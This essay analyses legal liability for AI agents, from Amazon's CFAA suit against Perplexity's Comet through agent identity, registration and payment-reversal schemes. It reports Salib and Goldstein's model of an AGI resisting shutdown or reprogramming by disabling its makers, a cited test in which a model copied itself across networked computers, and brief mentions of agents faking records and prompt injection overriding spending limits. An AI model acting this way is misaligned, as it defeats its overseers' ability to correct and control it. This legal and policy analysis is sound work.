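McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the appeals court as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. The dispute was over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy goods for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

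Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, and presented itself as Google's Chrome browser.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending the outcome of the case) against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had allowed. This fits *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule that a platform can revoke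 an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and, according to the legal-technology company HaystackID, ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. It never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

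At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the case was that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in, the financial website Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the three judges unanimously vacated the injunction. They based their reasoning on how the software works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that Perplexity did not itself enter Amazon's computers.

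Amazon argued in the alternative that Perplexity gained access through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers directed each step. The judges answered that the user gains access, with the Assistant's help. They said the Assistant could not have gained access itself, because the CFAA applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

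The judges also had to address *Power Ventures*. According to Ropes & Gray, they noted that this earlier decision had focused on authorisation and assumed access. The EFF, a digital-rights organisation that filed a brief in the case, called the result right both legally and technically.

The distinction is precise but small. Perplexity's servers determine what to click whether the click is sent from the user's laptop or from a data centre. If the agent ran in the data centre, the developer might well be the one gaining access, even though the user's request would be the same and Amazon would receive much the same requests. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' websites. Developers can thus influence, through design, whether they or their users are exposed to CFAA claims.

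The ruling is narrower than its headline suggests. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would be the one gaining access. The judges expressly left tort claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

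On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and had lost some of their power to set terms for those agents (filing summarised by MLex, 2026). The court refused the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Contract law has already worked for LinkedIn against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from its site. Ropes & Gray recall that LinkedIn lost an appeal under the CFAA, a federal hacking law, in 2022, but then won on breach of contract and obtained $500,000 and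 a permanent injunction.

Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon told users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. A company can block an agent without a court deciding who is responsible for it, which is one advantage of prevention over redress.

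This litigation affects who pays when money is stolen, although none of it concerns stolen money. Suppose users of one company's agent cause a website 10,000 separate losses of $100 each. If the developer is liable, the website can bring a single claim for $1 million. If only the users are liable, it needs 10,000 claims, each costing far more than $100 to pursue, and it will probably bring none. The chance of a penalty (q in the deterrence test) would then be close to zero even if the website knew every user's name.

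Proving a case against a user can be difficult too. HaystackID notes that the user's device may hold only part of the record, while the developer keeps logs of what the agent saw and did. If the developer is not a party to the case, the claimant may need a subpoena to get those logs, and the developer may delete them in the meantime.

### User, deployer or developer

Three parties may have to answer for it when an agent takes someone else's property: the user who set the task, the deployer who runs the agent as a service or within a business, and the developer who built it. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did when its research model spent a stranger's tokens.

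| Possible defendant | Main reason to hold them responsible | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chose the task and often receives the gain | May own little, and may not have foreseen the taking |
| Deployer | Sets permissions and spending limits | May be a small company with few assets |
| Developer | Can change the agent's behaviour for everyone | Is far removed from the particular taking |

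Who instructed the agent often matters little when the owner only wants the property back. The law of unjust enrichment can require whoever received the property to return it even if they did nothing wrong, with exceptions such as for people who bought it in good faith. Who gave the instructions matters more for damages and punishment, because these usually depend on what someone did, knew or failed to prevent.

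Deployers have had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

A user is not automatically excused because an AI agent exceeded its instructions. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even after forbidding it, if the wrong is closely enough connected with the job. The *Restatement* reaches a similar position on software by treating a program as its user's instrument. A malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

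However, sometimes there are no such consequences. Someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's wallet is responsible for the theft. Someone who gives an agent unlimited access to payment systems and never checks on it may be liable for negligence. But a user who sets sensible limits and asks for something harmless may have been neither dishonest nor careless. The victim then has to seek compensation from the deployer or developer, who may also have taken every precaution a court would consider reasonable. The victim can therefore bear the loss even though everyone involved is known and solvent.

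Since January 2026, defendants in California civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the other elements of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The law doesn't settle which of the people behind an agent should pay.

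A federal executive order of June 2026 addresses crimes committed with AI agents. A president cannot create crimes by order, so prosecutors still have to prove every element of an existing offence, including intent. That is easiest when a person has told the agent to commit the crime.

Strict liability would go further, because the victim would not have to show that anybody had been careless. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed it for advanced AI, together with punitive damages. Strict liability would give developers a reason to prevent takings that no user could foresee, but it would also make developers pay for some takings that users deliberately arranged, unless they could recover the money from those users.

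### Should AI agents own property and go to court?

These rules all require a human or a company behind the agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this approach will stop working once AI systems can operate without human oversight. They propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. They propose these rights for the sake of human safety, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

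The argument starts from a conflict between an AGI and the company that made it, which would own it under present law. If the AGI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AGI would have reason to resist, since it could not achieve its goals after being shut down or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace, much as in the failed pact to disarm.

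They consider two simpler legal remedies and reject both. Threatening an AGI with sanctions adds little if it already expects humans to turn it off. The other remedy is a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, but humans cannot credibly promise to respect it as AI systems become more capable. Such a right is also roughly zero-sum.

Contracts can make both sides better off. Humans might supply computing power for an AGI to use for its own purposes, and the AGI might supply a cure for a disease. If both sides expect a long series of trades, each has more to lose from a fight. Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. They rely on courts to enforce ordinary bargains, and on the value of future bargains to keep the peace. They also point out that corporations,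 which are non-human agents with their own goals, already have these rights.

In the production-appropriation models, the proposal would give AI systems a security share of their own, whereas the law today protects only their principals' property. The gains from trade are less certain to reduce fighting. If trade made computing power more valuable while its ownership stayed insecure, both sides could have more reason to fight over it, as with the oil-bearing land discussed earlier. The proposal therefore depends on courts that can protect property against very capable opponents, including the AI systems themselves.

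Humans must also have something to offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may keep a comparative advantage even if AI becomes better at every valuable task, because an AGI's time could be so valuable elsewhere that the AGI would still benefit from leaving some work to humans.

A more practical worry is that AI persons would be judgment-proof. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that year in *Of, For, and By the People* that people could use such persons as liability shields. A thief could act through an agent with an empty account, and the victim would win a judgment only against the agent, which couldn't pay it.

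An agent that is not allowed to own anything is certain to be judgment-proof, whereas one that earns and saves has something to lose. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein think AGIs need private-law rights before the law can impose enforceable duties on them. But the right to own property doesn't guarantee that an agent will have any. Lawmakers could require minimum assets or insurance, as Shavell proposed for human defendants, and they could keep principals liable alongside their agents. Company law provides an imperfect precedent for this. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of companies they have used as a sham, but unlike an AI agent, a company acts through people whom a court can imprison.

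Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI person owns 1,000 and is considering taking property worth 100. It has a 60% chance of being caught, in which case it would owe 300. The expected cost is 180, so taking the property doesn't pay. But if the AI first divides itself into ten copies, each a separate legal person owning 100, an enforcer can collect only 100 from the copy that takes the property. The expected cost falls to 60, and taking the property pays. Human owners can do something similar with subsidiary companies, but software can make copies faster and at lower cost.

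The natural response is to make all copies of an agent liable for one another's debts. In the example, this restores the expected cost to 180, provided the enforcer can show that the copies belong together. The taking becomes unprofitable if the enforcer can link a caught copy to the others in more than one case out of three. Joint liability is also suited to an AI that cares about a goal but not which copy pursues it, because seizing the whole group's resources would affect such an AI much more than switching off one copy.

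Joint liability can be unfair to copies of an agent that start out identical, because they may receive different instructions, work for different principals and never communicate. Making one copy pay for another's theft would then be like making a customer pay for a theft by a stranger who bought the same software. A fairer rule would group agents by who controls them or shares in their gains, but this is much harder to establish than whether two programs are identical.

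## Finding the agent and the person behind it

An owner whose wallet has been emptied may know only that some program sent a request at a certain time. To recover anything from the person responsible, the owner has to trace that request to a name. Many identity schemes for AI agents are meant to help, but an agent's identity covers several things, and a scheme may provide only some of them.

A check on an agent can be about continuity (is this the same agent as before?), authorisation (did someone with the right to allow this action allow it?) or responsibility (which legal person answers for it?). A website may recognise an agent from last week without knowing who runs it. An agent may carry proof that a customer approved a purchase while the customer stays anonymous. A company may openly own an agent that did something the company had forbidden.

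*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the tools in a similar way. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as number plates and a registry link a car to its driver. Certification attests to an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent. It can carry both kinds of information but need not carry either.

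### A signed request, step by step

Suppose Ana asks a company's shopping agent to buy a printer from an online shop. The agent signs its web requests with Web Bot Auth, a method that *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out as a draft internet standard.

The company first creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key for signing and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce one.

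When the agent contacts the shop, it sends a signature, the signature's expiry time and the address of the public key. The signature must cover the shop's web domain and the address of the key, but it does not have to cover the particular page or the content of the order. If it covers only the required parts, someone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

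The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. If the signature is valid, somebody holding a key from that address signed the request, and the shop can recognise the address later even if the company has changed its keys. Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent can also abandon its address and start again under another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol to let honest agents identify themselves to websites.

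The shop may then look up a description of the agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a standard card that lists the agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. Since the agent's side writes the card, a company name on it is only a lead until somebody checks it.

None of this shows that Ana asked for a printer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a delegation token that would link the agent to a user's existing credentials without revealing the user's identity. A token that lets the agent use Ana's account is weaker evidence of her request than one that lets it buy one printer for up to $200. A signed payment mandate can record that kind of detail.

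Somebody must also have a record that connects the token to Ana's real name in case something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep this record and disclose it when necessary, as internet providers disclose subscribers' details in criminal investigations.

| Step | Question it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a key | None yet | Whether this request came from the key's holder |
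| Checking the signature | Continuity | Who runs the agent, and for whom |
| Looking up the agent's card | None by itself | Whether the description is true |
| Checking the delegation token | Authorisation, within the token's terms | The user's name |
| Asking the intermediary for a verified name | Responsibility, at least as a starting point | Whether the person is within reach and can pay |

The key often belongs to a company with many customers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, distinguishes in *The age of agents* between bots that work for one company and agents that act for end users, often through another company's remote browser. It calls the second type signed agents. If one key serves 10,000 customers, a valid signature narrows the search to those 10,000, and finding the right one depends on the company's records.

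### Schemes in use or on trial

Signing is voluntary and was rare when researchers last surveyed it. Of the 30 deployed agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. More may sign now, but *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that some browsing agents do not identify themselves, which makes a voluntary system ineffective against them. It instead tries to recognise agents by their technical and behavioural fingerprints, which might reveal that a visitor is an agent but would not identify its owner.

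Agents have a reason to stay unrecognised, because a website that can recognise them can block them, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's assistant. Any scheme for identifying agents must also handle an enormous volume of traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, non-human traffic rose above half of all internet traffic this year, although that includes search engines and programs that collect training data.

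Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies similar signatures to shopping. An agent that Visa has approved can send a merchant a signed message about what it intends to do, with details that help the merchant recognise the customer. Card payments make it easier to identify the person responsible, because a bank has usually checked who the cardholder is. When an agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, there may be no bank that has checked the owner's identity.

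Companies also run directories, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for their own agents. Inside one company a directory can settle all three questions, because the employer already knows its staff and decides what each agent may do. Outsiders see much less. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person validly granted the authority. They also believe that people in most organisations use agents without approval, and a company directory will probably miss those agents.

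The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers identity and authorisation. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposed law, the AI AGENT Act, that would direct NIST to identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms. Common standards would help one company's systems read another's credentials, but they would not require anyone to carry a credential.

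### What the audits found

The best evidence on false and duplicate registrations comes from ERC-8004, a set of public registries that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent without permission. Each registration is a transferable token that belongs to a cryptocurrency wallet and should point to a file describing the agent. A second registry collects ratings from the agent's clients. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May.

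| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Registrations held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers who showed signs of coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

About 12,000 of the registrations, or 7%, had both a valid file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all entries. But concentrated ownership does not always mean that one person runs everything. A wallet associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

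Each entry belongs to a wallet, but a wallet is not a legal person. Xiong and colleagues looked for the organisations behind the 50 largest recipients on each blockchain, which together had received 48,260 registrations. The platforms they list account for 9,726 of these, or about 20%, and some of the links rest on descriptions and domain names that do not prove who controls the wallet. They did not identify the largest recipients on Ethereum (2,500 registrations) and BNB Smart Chain (3,200). Even a correct match may go out of date, because the tokens can be transferred without changing the agent's identifier.

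The ratings are no better. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and rate from there. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Ratings also have practically no upper or lower limit. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against using the plain average and expect users to select reviewers they trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for judging reviewers does not exist yet. A planned third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had not launched either.

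Registrations have continued to grow. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. It describes two ways people inflate such counts. Some register one agent through many wallets, apparently to collect free tokens, while others register many agents through one wallet. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second group.

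Inactive accounts are common elsewhere too. Ruan (2026) reports in *Governance by Design* that only about 12% of the more than 770,000 agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, were active during one study. These counts don't measure how many agents a court could trace to a person or company, but they do show that the number of registered agents is a very poor substitute for that figure.

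### Proposals for legal registration

Wallet holders can register agents by the thousand because registering costs little and commits them to nothing. The legal proposals would attach a responsible person, money or both to the registration. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that human legal identity is itself an invention. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also takes company law as a model. Blycha and colleagues call their scheme the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

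| Proposal | Who registers | Who checks | What an unregistered agent loses | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The person or company behind the agent, often through a platform | Platforms, certifiers and other agents | Dealings with anyone who insists on an ID | Pose as a human or an ordinary program |
| Hadfield and Koh | A person or company that accepts responsibility | Left open | Probably the ability to make contracts and use courts | Register a nominal owner, or falsify records |
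| Werbach | The deployer | A blockchain registry that insurers, courts and trading partners can consult | Legal protections such as limited liability | Stay out, or register with too little money |
| AULA | The responsible person, ideally when creating the agent | An independent registry, and each participant's software before it deals with the agent | Access to every participant that admits only registered agents | Deal with non-participants, or seize devices directly |

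Chan and colleagues rely mostly on customers and platforms to create demand for agent IDs. Customers may prefer an agent with a known person behind it, as passengers prefer a ride-hailing company that has verified its drivers, and platforms want to stop people from opening hundreds of fake accounts. But a website that serves both agents and ordinary software cannot simply turn away everyone without an ID, because ordinary programs have none. Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites but often did not check the sites, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

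Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes a contract or transaction to have a registered human or company accountable for everything the agent does. They acknowledge that this goes beyond most existing law, which rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control. Their alternative is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Either way, somebody has to decide how long an agent's record should last. A permanent record punishes bad behaviour but may also blacklist an agent for an accident. Agents may learn to erase or fake their records.

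Werbach proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds attributes and legal protections. According to Blycha and colleagues, the attributes include the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money available to pay claims, and a contract on how to resolve disputes. Werbach expects the registry's information to make insurance for agents workable, which would then encourage more registration without a government mandate.

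The bond is the most useful part for a victim because it can pay even when nobody finds the principal. In the earlier example, a taking gains 100 and creates a debt of 300. If an enforcer has a 60% chance of linking the taking to the registered agent and can draw on its bond at once, any bond above 167 makes the taking unprofitable (100/0.6 ≈ 167). But if the agent completes seven takings before anyone draws on the bond, the bond has to exceed 1,167. The size of the bond should therefore depend on how much the agent can take before someone stops it, which may be far more than its owner normally lets it spend.

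Werbach proposes limited liability as an incentive to register, but it also weakens deterrence. If registration limited a wealthy principal's loss to a bond of 120, taking would be profitable, as it was earlier for the principal who owned only 120. Werbach's safeguard is veil-piercing, in which a court disregards limited liability and makes the owner pay. The court can do this only if someone has identified the owner and there is proof against them.

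AULA is more demanding. It would require every agent that does anything consequential to be registered and linked to an identified legal person and to machine-readable documents stating what it may do. Software would check each significant action against those documents before the agent takes it. An owner would then find it harder to argue that an action fell outside anything they had contemplated, though Blycha and colleagues concede that what an owner wrote does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A government could run the registry or accredit an independent one. The registry would still depend on whoever maintains the protocols, currently Nooriam, the company that developed them.

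Of the proposals, AULA also deals most directly with orphan agents, whose deployer has died, dissolved, become anonymous or never existed as a legal person. Such an agent could not do business with participants. Registration at creation does not fully solve the problem, because a company can register an agent and later dissolve. The registration would have to lapse when the responsible person disappears.

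Governments have taken a few steps toward identifying agents and the people behind them. The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them in a public database, but most agents probably fall outside those categories. A draft law in Vietnam would let people link the electronic identity of software to that of its owner or lawful manager, and Estonia is testing ID codes for AI agents. Blycha and colleagues found no national digital identity framework in force that covers agents.

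### How identification fails

A thief with a stolen credential can act under another agent's name, so the trail leads to another victim. Ruan reports that a breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of the tokens that agents use to prove who they are. The trail also leads to the wrong agent when an owner lends a credential. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so a valid credential does not prove that an AI model is involved.

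Owners can also hold many identities, as the blockchain registries show, and switch to a new one when an old one gets a bad record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link the operator, the software version, the wallet's authority, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, rather than being just a name or wallet address. Verifying the operator matters most for preventing repeated taking, because a new agent then inherits its operator's record. An operator can get a clean record for a few cents if the registry verifies only wallets.

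The reverse problem arises when many copies share an identity. A log may show that one company's agent moved the money without showing which copy did it or for which customer. Chan and colleagues propose IDs for individual running copies, which could also link the helpers an agent creates back to the original. Such IDs may still be hard to apply. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that dozens of copies may work on one task, some exist only for seconds, and cooperating agents may come from different developers.

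As long as humans own everything the agents use, the law only needs to find the human behind an agent. To deter the agents themselves, it would also have to know which copies share goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. The paper suggests grouping agents in a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp, so that the law can deal with the group.

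Front companies are a more familiar obstacle to identification, because the registered name is real but somebody else is in control. This is a weakness of proposals to give agents companies of their own. An article in Fortune (2026) supports a Delaware plan for an "artificial intelligence company" because legal form would create a defined target for responsibility and damages. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who replies that legal status is neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders who could be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. If an AI company had no such officeholder, a victim could sue the company, but there would be no person to question.

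Someone who runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on private hardware can avoid all these schemes. There is no developer account to inspect, and the owner need not sign requests or join a registry. The agent might not have an owner who knows about it. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the computers trivial to break into. AULA would not prevent such break-ins. It could only stop the copies from buying computing power from participants or selling work to them, so its value depends on how many have joined.

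Suppose that tracing a taking requires that the request carried an ID, that a company kept the matching record, that the record contains a true name, and that the named person really was in control. If each condition holds independently 80% of the time, the chance of success is 41%. At 75% each it is 32%, already below the one-third break-even point for a wealthy principal in the earlier example. The chance is lower still when the taking is deliberate, because a thief needs to defeat only one condition and can choose the easiest, even if honest owners may satisfy all four nearly always. A thief could therefore still be hard to find with 90% of agents registered, unless the people holding valuable property refused to deal with the other 10%.

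### Privacy and exclusion

Compulsory registration would mainly burden people who steal nothing. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage them from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas. A leak could show which services a person's agent uses, which would help attackers target it with prompt injections.

One reply is that an agent can be traceable without being publicly named. Under AULA, the public register would omit names, and under Chan and colleagues' proposal, an intermediary could confirm that a real person is behind the agent without naming them. Blycha and colleagues add that an agent with a limited mandate reveals less about its owner than one that carries the owner's full login details. These measures address public exposure fairly well, but they do less to prevent abuse by the intermediary or the state, which depends on who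 may ask for the name and on what grounds.

Those rules can also loosen over time. India's Supreme Court upheld the country's digital identity system, Aadhaar, but struck down mandatory use by private companies. Parliament then allowed voluntary use, and in 2025 the government let more private organisations authenticate people through Aadhaar with its approval. A registry of agents set up to trace theft could acquire other uses in the same way, so the law that creates it would have to limit access.

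Registration can also exclude people. Somebody without an accepted identity document could not run an agent, and a bond that a bank could easily afford could stop a student or a small developer. Large platforms could use IDs to turn away competitors' agents, which is a reasonable fear after Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Werbach's tiers partly address the cost, because basic registration needs no bond, but preventing exclusion by platforms would need a separate rule on when a company may refuse a properly registered agent.

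The case for compulsion is much stronger for agents that hold or move property than for agents that only read and write. Limiting the duty to those agents would exempt most whistleblowers and many hobbyists, and setting a minimum value would exempt more. But if the minimum applied to each agent separately, owners could avoid the duty by splitting their money among many agents. The minimum would have to apply to the total that an owner's agents control, so somebody would still need to know which agents belong to the same owner, preferably an intermediary that does not publish the names.

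## Stopping, freezing and reversing payments

Banks, card companies and token issuers can act on a theft without knowing who committed it. They need to know which payment went wrong and where the money went, and they usually don't have to wait for a court, so they can help against agents whose principals nobody can trace. How much they can do depends on how the money moved. A card payment stays reversible for months, while a payment in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) becomes final within seconds or minutes.

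Theft becomes less profitable only when somebody freezes the money or takes it back from the thief. Compensating the victim does not always do this. If a bank refunds a customer from its own funds, the customer is made whole but the thief still has all the stolen money.

### From complaint to refund

| | US credit card | US bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bank that issued the card, then the card network if the merchant's bank contests the claim | The bank that received the money | The company that issued the token |
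| Main evidence | The customer's complaint and the merchant's records | Transfer details and a fraud report | A trail of wallet addresses, usually with a police request or court order |
| Time allowed | 60 days from the statement to complain, then at most 90 days to decide | No guaranteed period | No guaranteed period |
| Who bears a loss that nobody recovers | The merchant or a bank, if the payment was unauthorised | Usually the sender, if the sender approved the transfer | The owner |

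A cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the complaint, it can file a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank. That bank then collects from the merchant. The merchant can respond with evidence such as a delivery record, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. US law limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. When a thief poses as a merchant and disappears, the merchant's bank has to cover the chargeback, so it has good reason to check merchants before accepting them.

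Bank transfers are harder to undo. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but once the receiving bank has accepted a wire transfer, a recall usually needs that bank's consent. Under the process described in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the victim asks their own bank for a recall and a letter promising to cover the other bank's losses if the recall is wrongful. The victim also files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). If the case meets the criteria, an IC3 team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account.

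A request from the FBI can succeed after the victim's own efforts have failed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a case from August 2025 in which home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. The real attorneys contacted the receiving bank several times without success. When the FBI asked, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

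The United Kingdom gives consumers a right to reimbursement for many of these losses. Since October 2024, a bank whose customer has been tricked into making a domestic transfer must normally refund up to £85,000 within five business days. The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100, take up to 35 business days if it needs more information, and refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for thieves among its own customers.

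A stablecoin payment involves no merchant's bank or receiving bank, but the issuer may be able to block a wallet address. The victim reports the theft, investigators trace the tokens between addresses, and the police or a court asks the issuer to act. The issuer then adds the address to a blacklist in the token's software, which blocks any further transfers from it, so the tokens stay there. To compensate a victim, Tether, the issuer of the largest stablecoin, USDT, can destroy the blocked tokens and issue the same number to another address.

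### How agents pay

All these procedures assume that either a person approved each payment or a thief made it. An agent may pay while its owner is asleep, so payment companies are trying to record what the owner allowed and limit what the agent can spend.

Visa and Mastercard can give an agent a network token, which is a substitute card number. The network or the issuing bank can restrict the token to one agent, one merchant or a maximum amount, and can cancel it without replacing the owner's card. A thief who copies the token can do much less with it than with the card itself.

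Spending limits work best when the agent cannot change them. An instruction such as "never spend more than $200 a day" depends on the agent obeying it, and a prompt injection may override it. If the bank or the wallet software enforces the limit, an attacker who controls the agent still cannot exceed it. Suppose a wallet holds $10,000, the software allows $200 a day and the owner checks it once a week. A thief who gains control of the agent can take at most $1,400 before the owner's next check.

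Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds signed records called mandates. If the user is present, they sign the merchant's cart, which lists the exact items and prices. If the user is away, they sign their instructions in advance, including any limits on price, timing or products. A separate payment mandate lets the bank and the card network know that an agent took part.

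These records would help in a dispute over whether the user asked for a purchase, but they are less useful when the agent uses poor judgment. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. A signature can prove that the user allowed the spending, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted.

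More precise mandates would help. If the user had signed the dates, the airline's software could have rejected the booking. Wagman proposes that mandates also record users' priorities and the decisions they want to make themselves, such as approving anything nonrefundable. But users cannot foresee every mistake, and the more decisions they reserve for themselves, the less work the agent saves them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids the problem for now by requiring a person to approve every purchase.

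The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, has no chargebacks. An agent requests a web page or data, and the server replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a stablecoin payment for that amount and repeats the request. The server or a payment service checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain, and the server delivers the page or data. The exchange can take a few seconds.

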